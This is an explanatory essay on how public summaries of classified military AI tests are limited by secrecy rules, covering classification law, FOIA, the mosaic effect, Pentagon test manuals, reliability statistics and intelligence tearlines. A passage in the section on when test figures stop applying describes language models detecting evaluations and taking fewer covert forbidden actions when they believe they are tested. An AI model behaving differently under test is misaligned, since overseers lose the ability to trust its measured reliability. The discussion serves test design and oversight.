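# Publishing Summaries of Classified Evaluations of Military AI

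## How secrecy rules limit what can be said about a test

A classified evaluation is a test whose results only people with a security clearance and a need to know may read. Governments have long tested weapons this way and now test military AI systems this way too. Sometimes they release a public summary, which here means any text open to everyone that reports some of the findings. The shortest summaries report only that the system passed.

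An outsider who reads that news learns only that somebody with access to the results was satisfied with them. The number of trials, the passing score, the failures and the conditions that caused them all stay in the secret report. In the United States, the public record has recently shrunk. The government has tested AI models under a secret framework since June 2026, and in August Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office had pulled all its public reports from its website.

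Public summaries are vague partly because secrecy rules determine who may release what. Officials who hold the full results cannot publish more of them at will.

### Who may classify a test result

Presidents set almost all American secrecy rules. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which Congress covered in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026). President Barack Obama issued the present rules in December 2009 as *Executive Order 13526*. They were still in force in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives body that supervises classification, cited the order as their source in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

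Under Obama's order, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have the authority to classify. The government must own, produce or control the information. The information must fall into one of eight categories. The official must also judge that its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe that damage. The president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with a written delegation have the authority to classify. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that the Defense Department alone has hundreds of officials with this authority.

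Two of the eight categories matter most for tests. Section 1.4(a) covers military plans, weapons systems and operations. Section 1.4(g) covers "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" that relate to national security, along with those of installations, infrastructure and plans. Test results fit that wording closely because they describe what a system can do or where it is vulnerable. A finding therefore rarely falls outside the category, and the decision to classify it depends on the damage that disclosure is expected to cause.

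The expected damage also determines the classification level. Information is Confidential if its release could cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". An official in significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and one in doubt between two levels must choose the lower. Every classification decision sets an end date, normally after ten years and at most after twenty-five. A report classified in 2026 would therefore normally be declassified in 2036, or in 2051 at the latest under the ordinary rule. Even then, an agency head may withhold details whose release would impair advanced technology in a weapon system or reveal a current vulnerability. Few AI systems are likely to still be in service when their test reports are declassified.

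Obama also barred officials, under section 1.7, from classifying information in order to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment to a person or agency. This gives the public only limited protection, because the same finding can be both embarrassing and sensitive. If an AI system mistakes ambulances for missile launchers, that embarrasses the office that bought it, but it is also a weakness an enemy could use. An official who classifies the finding because of the weakness obeys the rule, even if the official is also glad to avoid the embarrassment. Outsiders can't tell which of the two was the reason for classifying it.

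Anyone with authorised access may challenge a classification, and the director of ISOO can require an agency to declassify what it has classified in violation of the order. Disputes can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, made up of senior officials and experts, whose rulings bind the whole government unless the president overturns them. ISOO reported that the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, over half of them because an agency had missed its own deadline for an answer.

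### From the secret report to a public text

A classified report is rarely secret in its entirety. The agency that writes it must show which portions are classified, and at what level, and which are not. The writers do this by putting a letter or two in brackets at the start of each paragraph, such as U for unclassified or S for Secret. This is called portion marking, and it gives anyone who later wants to publish part of the report an initial guide to what is safe to release.

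Under the order, anyone who extracts or summarises classified information must respect the original classification decision and carry the markings into the new document. A one-sentence summary of a Secret finding is therefore Secret by default. Most classification decisions are derivative ones of this kind. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies made 49 million derivative decisions and 58,501 original ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. The power to remove the marking belongs to the official who classified the information, that official's successor or supervisor, or someone with delegated declassification authority. The person who approves release is therefore often not the evaluator, and may never have watched a trial.

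Material from the report can reach the public in three ways, and what an outsider can read differs considerably between them.

An authorised official can declassify a fact, such as a system's overall failure rate, by deciding that it no longer needs protection. Anyone may then state that fact in any document. Leaked information stays classified, even after a newspaper has printed it.

A reviewer redacts an existing report by blacking out the classified words and releasing the rest. The released text is still in the evaluators' own words, and readers can usually see where text is missing and roughly how much.

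Another way to publish a summary is to write a new text that leaves out the secret information. Obama's order encourages this by saying that, whenever practicable, classifiers should prepare a version at the lowest possible classification level or in unclassified form, or move the secrets into a classified addendum. The new text reads smoothly, but it is weaker as evidence because no black bars show readers where information is missing. If the writer wants to include a number that is still secret, someone with the authority to declassify it must do so first.

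*Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires American intelligence agencies to make the sanitised version of a secret report match the original in facts, judgments, confidence levels and the language of probability. The directive applies to intelligence analysis, not weapons test reports. Even if testers followed the same rule, a summary could still leave out important results. "The system passed" is consistent with a secret report in which the system passed overall but did badly at night.

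### Asking for the report

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may request a test report from a federal agency without waiting for a published summary, and the agency must release it unless an exemption applies. *Coalition opposition to the Defense Department’s proposal to exempt controlled unclassified information* (2026), signed by the American Civil Liberties Union and some forty others, lists the exemptions most relevant here. Exemption 1 protects properly classified records, Exemption 3 protects information that other statutes shield, Exemption 5 covers deliberative communications and Exemption 6 covers privacy. Exemption 1 will usually account for most of the redactions in a classified test report.

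A requester can also ask the agency to review a particular document for declassification. Under Obama's order, the request must describe the document well enough for the agency to find it with reasonable effort, which is hard for someone who does not know that a test took place. If the record's existence is classified, the agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it exists. The agency may also classify information after the request arrives, provided a senior official takes part and decides document by document.

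Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is material that is not classified but that agencies still keep from general circulation. The coalition gives military housing safety reports and contractor performance reviews as examples. A separate order, Executive Order 13556, governs the CUI label, and under it the label alone does not affect whether the law requires disclosure. A requester can therefore still obtain a page of a test report marked CUI through FOIA, unless one of the exemptions covers it.

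*Treatment Under Freedom of Information Act of Certain Department of Defense National Security Information*, a draft law the Pentagon sent to Congress on June 25, 2026, would let the defence secretary exempt some controlled unclassified information (CUI) from disclosure. The information would have to reveal vulnerabilities in defence operations or programmes that would likely cause significant disruption or damage if exploited, and the public interest in release must not outweigh the harm to the department. The secretary would give written reasons, which the public could request.

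The coalition replies that the government can already classify anything truly dangerous, and that the draft would replace independent court oversight with the secretary's own discretion. The second point is especially strong for AI tests, because an unclassified account of how a system fails is almost by definition an account of a vulnerability. The draft would therefore make the part of a test report most useful to an outsider the easiest to withhold.

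### Harmless facts that add up

A reviewer who clears each sentence separately can still release a secret, because facts that reveal nothing on their own can reveal something when combined. This is called the mosaic effect. Suppose testers fly 1,000 drones at an AI detection system and publish only that it missed 4 percent of them. A contractor's brochure mentions that 800 of the flights took place by day, and an official tells a conference that the system missed just 1 percent of drones in daylight. A reader can now calculate the unpublished miss rate at night. The system missed 40 drones in total and 8 by day, so it missed the other 32 in 200 night flights, or 16 percent.

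Obama's order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that the separate items do not, and that meets the ordinary standards for secrecy. This makes a public summary hard to draft, because the compilation has no clear limit. The reviewer has to consider what contractors, allies and other agencies have already said, and guess what they will say next. Lawrence raised the same concern about a Pentagon pilot programme, announced in October 2026, that uses AI to help manage classification, because releasing separate pieces faster could make it easier for an adversary to put them together.

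### Failure rates and failure modes

The drone example also shows why AI tests are so hard to summarise. The 4 percent is a failure rate. The weakness at night is a failure mode, a particular way in which the system goes wrong together with the conditions that bring it about. The two are related by simple arithmetic. The overall rate is an average of the rates under each condition, weighted by how often the testers tried that condition:

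0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 16% = 4%

The testers chose the weights of 0.8 for day and 0.2 for night, but in war the enemy can choose when to attack. An enemy who knows only the 4 percent miss rate, and flies by day and night in the same proportions as the testers, needs 17 drones for an even chance that at least one gets through, assuming each miss is independent of the others. An enemy who knows that the system is weaker at night, and attacks only then, needs four. Publishing the overall rate therefore reveals roughly how large an attack has to be, but publishing the failure mode reveals much more. It can also make the published rate wrong, because attackers will move to the conditions where the system is weakest.

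The public needs to know how the system fails for much the same reason. A citizen, a legislator or an allied government deciding whether to trust the system would want to know that it misses about one drone in six after dark, and that the overall miss rate of four percent sounds tolerable because four-fifths of the trials took place in daylight. No published wording can inform them without also informing a hostile air force. A vaguer sentence, such as "performance declined in some lighting conditions", helps the public less and still shows the enemy where to start looking.

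Disclosing a defect in older equipment often does little harm once the manufacturer has fixed it, for example by replacing a cracked seal that made a missile fail. An AI system that learned its behaviour from data may have no part that corresponds to the fault. Testers then describe the failure by the inputs that cause it, such as an angle, a paint pattern or a form of words, and an accurate description of those inputs is close to a set of instructions for causing the failure. Retraining may remove the weakness completely or only partly, so it can remain long after the test.

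### The case for secrecy

The government's strongest argument for secrecy is that release is nearly irreversible. Under Obama's order, an agency can reclassify information it has properly declassified and released only if it can recover the information without drawing undue attention to it, which is hardly ever possible once something is on the internet. An agency that withholds too much can release more later, but if it reveals too much about a weapon in use, it cannot undo the disclosure, and the crews who rely on the weapon bear the consequences. Adversaries employ analysts to read whatever is published, and they need to find only one usable weakness. On this view, a reviewer who cannot foresee how the pieces will combine is right to withhold more than any single piece seems to warrant.

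Secrecy also allows for oversight, because cleared officials, commanders and members of Congress can read the full findings and act on them without revealing them to an enemy. Testers may write more frankly for these readers than for the public. If an agency published failure modes only when they were mild, an enemy could infer from its silence that a system had serious ones, which is a reason to publish none.

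This is a good argument for withholding the night-time figure in the drone example. It is a weaker one for withholding the number of trials or the standard for a pass, which would often tell an enemy little. Officials also withhold much that the argument does not cover. The Public Interest Declassification Board is the official body that advises the president and Congress on these matters. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) records a discussion of how "chronic overclassification" slows the sharing of intelligence. In the October 2026 memorandum that launched the AI pilot, which Lawrence reviewed, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg blamed outdated procedures for incorrect classifications and for delays that erode public trust.

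Obama's order lets an agency declassify information that still meets every test for secrecy in "exceptional cases" when the public interest in disclosure outweighs the expected damage. The agency head or a senior agency official makes this decision at their discretion, and the provision gives outsiders no right to challenge it in court.

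## What a reader must know to judge whether an AI system is reliable

A system's reliability is how often it does what it should, under stated conditions, without a harmful failure. To judge it from a public summary, a reader needs answers to eight questions:

- What task did the system perform, and in what conditions?
- How many trials did the testers run in each condition?
- How many of those trials ended in failure?
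- How far might the true failure rate be from the measured one?
- What kinds of failure occurred, and how much harm would each do in real use?
- Which version did the testers try, and which version do troops have now?
- Who ran the test, and were they independent of the developer?
- Did any of the testers disagree with the conclusion?

American military testers already have to record most of this, so a summary that omits an answer usually omits something the secret report contains.

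### What the Pentagon asks its testers to record

The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on December 9, 2024. They cover operational testing, in which real users try a system in combat-like conditions, and live fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how much damage it can do.

The manual's strictest rules concern data. A model may do well on its training data simply because it has memorised the examples, so testers must not use that data to measure performance in the field. Developers and testers share one set of test data so that both measure the model in the same way. The testers keep a second set to themselves, which must share no items with the developers' data, represent real operations, and include examples unlike those the model learned from.

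The test strategy must also include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. For a system that identifies military vehicles, accuracy is the percentage of all vehicles it labels correctly. Precision is the share of the vehicles it labels military that really are military, so a system with low precision often directs its users to civilian vehicles. Recall is the share of the military vehicles present that the system finds, and low recall means it misses many enemy vehicles.

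Besides scoring a system's performance, testers must evaluate the consequences of possible errors and whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour in time to react. Live fire testers must try deliberate attacks, including data poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from, and evasion, which uses inputs designed to fool the model. Test plans must explain when and how often developers retrain the model, including during the test, and track the changes between versions.

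The manual relies on its parent document, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), for the rules on reports. Testers must use a system that represents the one troops will receive, and must report the test conditions, how they collected the data, the test's limitations and the data. The armed service's own test agency and the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent weapons tester, analyse the results separately. An outsider who could read both analyses would see whether they agreed.

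The manual sets no pass mark, minimum number of trials or required level of statistical confidence. It leaves those choices to the people who plan each test. It also does not require a team to record that a member dissented.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) is for teams that test systems still in development. It recommends statistical methods that quantify uncertainty, and a written statement of acceptable behaviour and tolerable risk before deployment. It also distinguishes the quality of each trial from the coverage of the whole set, meaning the range of conditions in which testers understand the system. Repeating one trial a thousand times shows how much the system varies in that condition, but it shows very little about how the system behaves in others.

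A count of failures is not enough to judge reliability, as a case in the guidebook shows. Before the flight test of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, a team of experts looked for ways the aircraft, its software and its human controllers could together cause an accident. Although the aircraft had already been through the mandatory safety reviews, the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear procedures for handing control between human and machine. The testers processed 49 changes to their procedures. A failure rate would not have included any of these hazards, because the flight test had not yet taken place.

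### Whether the rules still apply, and to what

The manual was still in force in the summer of 2026, as far as the official record shows. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, a list from the Department of War (the name the Pentagon now uses), has entries as late as July 2026 and includes the manual with no changes. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* of the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the military's buyers, has entries up to April 2026 and shows no replacement for the parent instruction. The September 2025 guidebook isn't in that log, but it is only advice.

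The Pentagon may revise its testing policies. In December 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in *Weapon Systems Testing* that the Pentagon needed to update these policies to support its plans for faster modernisation.

A bigger problem is that the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI. The Pentagon promised to extend it once test procedures for those technologies mature. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command has already used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, in an operation called Epic Fury, through Palantir's military platform, the Maven Smart System. A public summary stating that such a system "met all applicable test requirements"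 could therefore be true even if the main requirements for testing AI did not apply to it.

The guidebook covers systems that act physically in the world and excludes aids that only advise a human. The Department of Defense's companion guidebook, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), fits those aids better. It calls for continuing evaluation because developers keep refining their models.

### An invented evaluation

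Later sections use the following invented example to compare ways of publishing results. An army buys a target-recognition aid, software that examines drone video and labels each vehicle as military or civilian. A human operator sees the label and decides what to do. The aid learned from labelled images, so the manual would apply to it.

The army's operational test agency, which is independent of the developer, runs 660 trials, 600 in clear weather and 60 with smoke on the ground and the drone's video link jammed. In each trial the aid labels one vehicle, and half of the vehicles are military. The aid passes if it mislabels fewer than 5 percent of vehicles overall, a threshold the agency set in advance.

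| Conditions | Trials | Military vehicles missed | Civilian vehicles labelled military | All errors | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 600 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1.0% | 0.4% to 2.2% |
| Smoke and jamming | 60 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 15.0% | 7.1% to 26.6% |
| Pooled | 660 | 8 | 7 | 15 | 2.3% | 1.3% to 3.7% |

The aid passes. The secret report also contains three facts that the table does not.

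The aid missed four military vehicles in smoke, all of which had a striped tarpaulin over the engine. The testers had put the tarpaulin on only five vehicles, all in the smoke trials, so the aid missed four of the five. An enemy could cheaply cause the same failure by covering its vehicles' engines with similar tarpaulins.

The agency tested version 3.1. The developer has since retrained the aid on new images, and units in the field now use version 3.4. Nobody has repeated the trials.

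One of the five testers refused to endorse the conclusion and argued in a written dissent that the army should not use the aid in smoke. The tester also argued that 60 trials, all on the same two afternoons, were too few to show how badly the aid might perform there.

### How much a number of trials can prove

A measured failure rate is an estimate, and chance alone can make it too high or too low. Suppose that a system fails each trial with the same probability *p*, and that one trial's result does not affect another's. The probability of exactly *k* failures in *n* trials is then given by the binomial formula:

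P(k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The testers know *n* and the number of failures, and want to estimate *p*. The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives the range of values of *p* that fit the result reasonably well. The upper limit of a 95 percent interval is the value of *p* at which that many failures or fewer would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. The lower limit is the value at which that many or more would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. Intervals made this way contain the true rate at least 95 percent of the time.

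In the smoke trials, the aid made 9 errors in 60 trials, a rate of 15 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for its true error rate runs from 7.1 to 26.6 percent, so the trials cannot distinguish an aid that mislabels one vehicle in fourteen from one that mislabels more than one in four. A reader given the 15 percent figure without the number of trials could not see this uncertainty.

The calculation is simpler when a system never fails. If its true reliability is *R*, the chance that it completes *n* trials without a failure is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times, or Rⁿ. To claim reliability of at least *R* with confidence *C*, testers need enough trials to make a perfect score by a worse system unlikely, so that Rⁿ is no more than 1 − C. Solving for *n* gives:

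n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

To show 99 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence, testers need 299 trials without a failure (ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1, rounded up). If they plan to tolerate one failure, they need 473 trials. To show 99.9 percent reliability at the same confidence, they need 2,995 trials without a failure, which is easy with stored images but very expensive with real vehicles and crews.

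A reader can use the rule of three without a calculator. After *n* trials with no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. (The 3 comes from ln(0.05), which is about −3.) "No failures in 30 trials" is therefore compatible with a system that fails one time in ten. Even if the target-recognition aid had made no errors in smoke, 60 trials would only have shown that its error rate there was probably below 5 percent.

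The clear-weather result is also weaker than it seems. Six errors in 600 trials is a measured reliability of 99 percent, but at 95 percent confidence the trials show only that reliability is at least about 98 percent. That may be good enough, but if a summary reports only "99 percent reliable," readers can't tell whether the figure is the measured rate or the lower bound.

### What the pooled rate hides

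The pooled rate of 2.3 percent is calculated correctly, but it does not describe the aid's performance in either condition. The agency's own figures show that the aid passes overall but exceeds the 5 percent pass mark in smoke and jamming. Uncertainty does not change either result, since the pooled interval ends at 3.7 percent and the interval for smoke and jamming starts at 7.1 percent.

Chance does not plausibly explain the difference. The smoke trials made up one-eleventh of the total but produced nine of the fifteen errors. If smoke and jamming had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur less than once in a million tests.

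As with the drone detector, the pooled rate depends on the mix of trials. If the testers had run equal numbers of trials in each condition and found the same two error rates, the pooled rate would have been 8 percent and the aid would have failed. If they had run another 600 clear-weather trials with the same error rate, the pooled rate would have fallen to 1.7 percent. This can happen without anyone intending it, because clear-weather trials are cheaper and easier to schedule. A test programme therefore tends to collect more of them, and the pooled rate falls even though the aid has not changed.

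A single error rate also hides which kinds of error the system makes, because it treats a missed tank the same as a bus mislabelled as military. In smoke, the aid labelled 5 of 30 civilian vehicles as military, compared with 2 of 300 in clear weather. For most readers this would be the most important finding in the report, since an operator who trusts the label may attack civilians.

Precision can mislead in a related way, because it depends on how many of the vehicles are military. In the smoke trials, half the vehicles were military, and 26 of the 31 that the aid labelled military really were, a precision of 84 percent. If the aid examined 1,000 vehicles in smoke near a town, where only 50 were military, the same error rates would lead it to label about 43 military vehicles correctly and about 158 civilian ones wrongly. Its precision would fall to about 21 percent, even though the aid was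 just as good as in the test.

A pooled error rate is defensible because a buyer comparing two products needs some overall score. If the testers match the mix of trials to the mix of conditions expected in use, the pooled rate is the right forecast of total errors. This defence requires that the testers publish the mix of trials and that the enemy not change the mix of conditions.

### When the test figures no longer apply

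All of these formulas assume that the system will be used in conditions similar to those of the test. They measure the error from running a limited number of trials, but they cannot correct for trials that do not resemble actual use.

The most common difference is in conditions. The guidebook lists dozens of factors that may affect an autonomous system, including sun angle, snow, vegetation, bystanders and an adversary's actions, and estimates that they could easily combine into billions or trillions of situations. Testers can sample only a few. With older equipment, they could often use physics to fill the gaps. For example, an engine that works at 10 and 30 degrees will almost certainly work at 20. Such inferences are less reliable for learned models. In a presentation on testing AI-enabled systems, CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon centre for cybersecurity and information systems, warned that small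 and sometimes undetectable changes to an input can alter the output.

The dissenting tester's complaint about the two afternoons also matters statistically. The binomial formula assumes that the trials are independent. If the smoke happened to be unusually thick on one of those days, it affected thirty or so trials at once, and the 60 trials provide less information than 60 independent ones would. The true range of uncertainty is then wider than 7.1 to 26.6 percent. To detect this, a reader needs to know not only the number of trials but also how many separate days, places and crews they came from.

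An enemy can also change the conditions on purpose. In the smoke trials the aid missed 4 of 30 military vehicles, or 13 percent. If the enemy learns about the tarpaulin and fits one to every vehicle, the relevant miss rate becomes 4 out of 5. Five trials are too few for a precise estimate, and the exact interval runs from 28 to 99 percent, but even 28 percent is about twice the miss rate across all 30 vehicles.

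A software update makes test results an even less reliable guide to performance in use. All 660 trials tested version 3.1, so they cannot show how version 3.4 performs in smoke. The army could rerun the old trials on the new version as a first check, though the developer may by then have trained the aid on similar scenes. To claim 99 percent reliability for version 3.4 from new trials alone, the army would need another 299 without an error.

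Some autonomous systems keep learning in the field, so their behavior can change without a software release. The guidebook describes test results for such systems as only a snapshot. In its example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches, learns to avoid brown surfaces, and may then avoid brown ground it could safely cross. These systems are not yet widespread, but even a model that never changes can become less accurate if the enemy buys new vehicles or the season changes. The manual therefore requires testers to enable timely detection of drift in the data.

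Without monitoring after deployment, nobody would know when an AI system's published failure rate had gone out of date, and it is unclear how often military systems are monitored. In October 2026 the GAO published a survey of 10 officials who worked on 10 military AI projects, including tools to identify targets. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of them did not know whether their project would be continuously monitored after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the survey covered only 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects.

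A model may also behave differently because it is under test. An image classifier like the invented aid may rely on some feature of the test range, such as a familiar hillside, that is absent in war. Language models raise a harder problem because they can detect clues that a situation is artificial. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. That alone does not show that the models act differently when tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) tested for an effect on behaviour and found that models took fewer covert, forbidden actions when their written reasoning treated the situation as a test.

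Withholding the test data from developers, as the manual requires, does not solve this. It prevents a model from learning the answers in advance, but the model may still detect that it is being tested. Running more trials does not help either. Imagine a model that fails once in 1,000 trials when it detects a test and once in 20 when it does not. If it detects every test, it has a 74 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. The testers would then report, with no error in their calculations, that it was at least 99 percent reliable at 95 percent confidence, but in the field it would fail five times as often as a model that was 99 percent reliable.

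## Tearline versions of secret reports

American intelligence agencies routinely use tearlines to share the substance of a secret report with people who aren't allowed to read it. A tearline is a part of the report rewritten so that it can have a lower classification or fewer limits on sharing. The name suggests a sheet of paper whose less sensitive half a reader can tear off and pass on.

Suppose an informant tells an American officer, at a meeting in a foreign capital, that two members of an extremist group plan to bomb commuter trains in Chicago in June. The full report describes the informant and the meeting. The tearline version contains only the plan, the city and the month, with a note on how credible the source is. The Chicago police can then put more officers on the platforms without learning the informant's identity.

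The same method could turn a secret test report into text for a wider audience, but it suits intelligence reports much better than test reports.

### What the rules require

The rules for tearlines are in *Tearline Production and Dissemination* (Intelligence Community Directive 209), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies. The directive took effect on September 6, 2012, and remains on ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*.

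A tearline must give the substance of the report without identifying sensitive sources, methods or other operational information. Writers may also leave out other material, including anything about covert action or counterintelligence and anything a foreign government supplied under restrictions. An agency head can exempt more if the Director of National Intelligence agrees beforehand. The facts and judgments that remain must be consistent with the original.

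Agencies must generally attach a tearline to any report that contains threat information. The duty is strictest for threat reports marked ORCON, a label that lets the agency that wrote the report control who else may see it. National Intelligence Estimates, the president's daily brief and finished assessments that draw on all sources are exempt from the ORCON rule, but recipients may still request a tearline for them. The agency normally has seven days to respond, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

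The agency that wrote the original also controls the wording. A requester can propose language to suit a particular use, but the originating agency must approve it. If the agency refuses a request, it must give a reason, and the requester can appeal to the head of the same agency. Agency heads can take disputes they cannot settle to the Director of National Intelligence.

Many tearlines are still classified. ODNI asks for a lower classification only "when possible", so the tearline of a Top Secret report may itself be Secret. Agencies must write an unclassified tearline when a raw, unevaluated threat report identifies particular Americans, targets or places in the United States, or methods of attack. They must then label the source "potentially credible" if they have a basis for believing it, or "undetermined" if they know too little to judge.

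### From the 9/11 Commission to writing for release

The present rules grew out of the inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001. *How to Do It?*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report (July 2004), criticised the "need to know" rule because it assumes that officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. The National Security Agency had information that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, one of the hijackers, in January 2000, but the agency did not distribute it and nobody asked for it.

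The commission proposed that authors separate the data from the sources and methods when they first create a report. The report would begin with the most shareable version that was still meaningful. Any reader could then ask for more, and the network would record who gained access.

In September 2004 the intelligence agencies received guidelines for tearline reporting, which Directive 209 later replaced. That December, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which required the president to issue guidelines so that agencies would provide information "in its most shareable form" and named tearlines as one way to do so, according to Aftergood (2012), in *DNI Directive Promotes Use of “Tearline” Documents*.

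A tearline written after the report is finished can only use what the report already contains. ODNI's *Write for Maximum Utility* (2008), the first version of a companion rule called Directive 208, required analysts to consider who else might use a report before they wrote it. They had to describe sources without revealing them, consult the officials who approve release, and structure the text so that colleagues could reuse parts of it. Each tearline also had to carry an identifier that let a reader with the right clearance trace it back to the full report.

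The 2008 directive acknowledged that the more widely an agency distributes a report, the less it can reveal about the quality of the sources. This conflict matters even more for tests. ODNI suggested numerical scales or broad statements of credibility as substitutes, and noted that unclassified tearlines about terrorist threats already used them.

In the current version of Directive 208, from January 2017, ODNI ranked five principles by importance, with knowing the customer first and transparency to the public last. It also told agencies to give priority, where appropriate, to sharing with NATO and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

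### How often agencies share, and whether it helps

Public audits do not appear to count tearlines, so the evidence on their use is indirect. The closest figures are in the *2010 Report on the Interagency Threat Assessment and Coordination Group (ITACG)*, by the Program Manager for the Information Sharing Environment, the federal official who oversaw the sharing of terrorism information. The ITACG brought local police officers, firefighters and health workers into the National Counterterrorism Center to press for intelligence that their colleagues could use.

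In the year to September 2010, the group asked agencies to lower the classification of 74 intelligence products. The agencies agreed to 58 requests, refused ten because of sensitive sources, and had yet to decide on six. They granted 85 percent of the requests they had decided. However, the group chose which products to ask about and may have left out those it expected agencies to refuse.

The recipients had mixed opinions. The Department of Homeland Security surveyed users of its intelligence products in 2010, and the vast majority rated them "very important" or "critical" to their work. Directors of fusion centers, the state and city offices that pool threat information, said the products had improved but wanted them sooner. GAO's *Information Sharing* (2009) covered local and tribal officials near the borders. Most of those whom federal agencies had not consulted about their needs also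 said they had received no useful information.

Classification continued to limit sharing. *Review of Domestic Sharing of Counterterrorism Information* (March 2017), by the Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community, DHS and DOJ, drew on more than 450 interviews and found that differing clearance requirements could keep state and local officials out of classified systems. Officials without access to those systems cannot read a tearline that is still Secret. *How good is the government at threat information sharing* (C4ISRNET, 2019) reported that a later group of inspectors general found that sharing of cybersecurity information had improved but that classification levels were still a barrier.

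All of these findings concern access, relevance and speed. They show little about accuracy, because a police chief who receives only the tearline cannot compare it with the original. Some agencies check the text internally, but recipients still have to trust the agency. For example, the Treasury's cybersecurity office rewrites intelligence for banks at an unclassified level, and the department's intelligence office verifies the information before the banks receive it, according to the IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025).

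### Publication takes another decision

Tearlines are meant for police forces, allies, companies and other agencies that will act on the information. Aftergood noted in 2012 that Directive 209 does not explicitly cover sharing with the public. Even unclassified text can be subject to limits on circulation. The cover of the inspectors general's 2025 report is marked "unclassified" above a warning that recipients may not pass it on without permission, although the Justice Department's inspector general has posted the report online.

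Tearlines can lead to public warnings through the National Terrorism Advisory System. When the Department of Homeland Security considers an alert about a terrorist threat, the intelligence agencies must supply tearlines on request, so the originating agency decides what each tearline contains. The Secretary of Homeland Security separately decides whether to issue the alert, after any necessary coordination with the agencies that provided the information.

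Directive 209 binds only the intelligence agencies, so an army's operational test agency has no duty under it to write tearlines for weapons tests. A citizen cannot use the directive's procedures to request a tearline or appeal, because they serve people who already receive intelligence reports.

The army could adopt the procedure voluntarily, but tailored versions would create a mosaic risk. If the army gave an ally the invented target-recognition aid's clear-weather results and gave the public its overall results, anyone who saw both texts could work out the results in smoke.

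### In a test, the method is the evidence

The warning about the Chicago trains is useful even if the police never learn where it came from. They can watch the stations, and if the warning is false, the main harm is some wasted shifts. A label such as "potentially credible" helps them decide how many officers to send.

A test result depends on how it was obtained much more than an intelligence report does. If a writer removes the number of trials, the mix of conditions and the software version as "methods", readers can't weigh the remaining claim. A credibility label is a poor substitute because the test agency would be grading its own work, whereas an intelligence agency that labels an informant is at least judging someone else.

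Public versions of other government reports can also lose this kind of detail. In January 2026, GAO released a public version of a restricted audit of the terrorist watchlist. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the original had included the total number of encounters that state, local and tribal police had with people on the list. Without such a total, readers who know the number of problems cannot calculate the rate.

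A defender of tearlines could answer that testers need not remove their methods, since Directive 209 protects *sensitive* sources and methods, and revealing the number of trials doesn't endanger anyone the way naming an informant does. This is largely right, but it means that a test report has to be divided in a different place. The Chicago report's finding can be shared while its method stays secret, whereas the report on the aid can share most of its method but not its most important finding, which is how to make the aid fail.

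Some test methods are also sensitive. If the jammer in the smoke trials copied an enemy's equipment, a full description of the jammer could reveal what American intelligence knows about that equipment.

### A tearline for the target-recognition aid

A conscientious writer who followed Directive 209 might produce this text from the secret report on the aid:

> The army's operational test agency, which is independent of the developer, tested a software aid that labels vehicles in drone video as military or civilian. The aid met its accuracy requirement, mislabelling fewer than 5 percent of vehicles overall. It was less accurate when visibility was poor and communications were disrupted.

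Every sentence is consistent with the secret report. The table compares the text with the eight questions a reader needs answered to judge reliability.

| Question | What the tearline contains | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Task and conditions | The task, and a vague description of the difficult conditions | Partly |
| Trials in each condition | Nothing | No |
| Number of failures | An upper limit on the overall error rate | Partly |
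| Uncertainty | Nothing | No |
| Kinds of failure and their harm | Nothing | No |
| Version tested and version in use | Nothing | No |
| Who ran the test | An agency independent of the developer | Yes |
| Dissent | Nothing | No |

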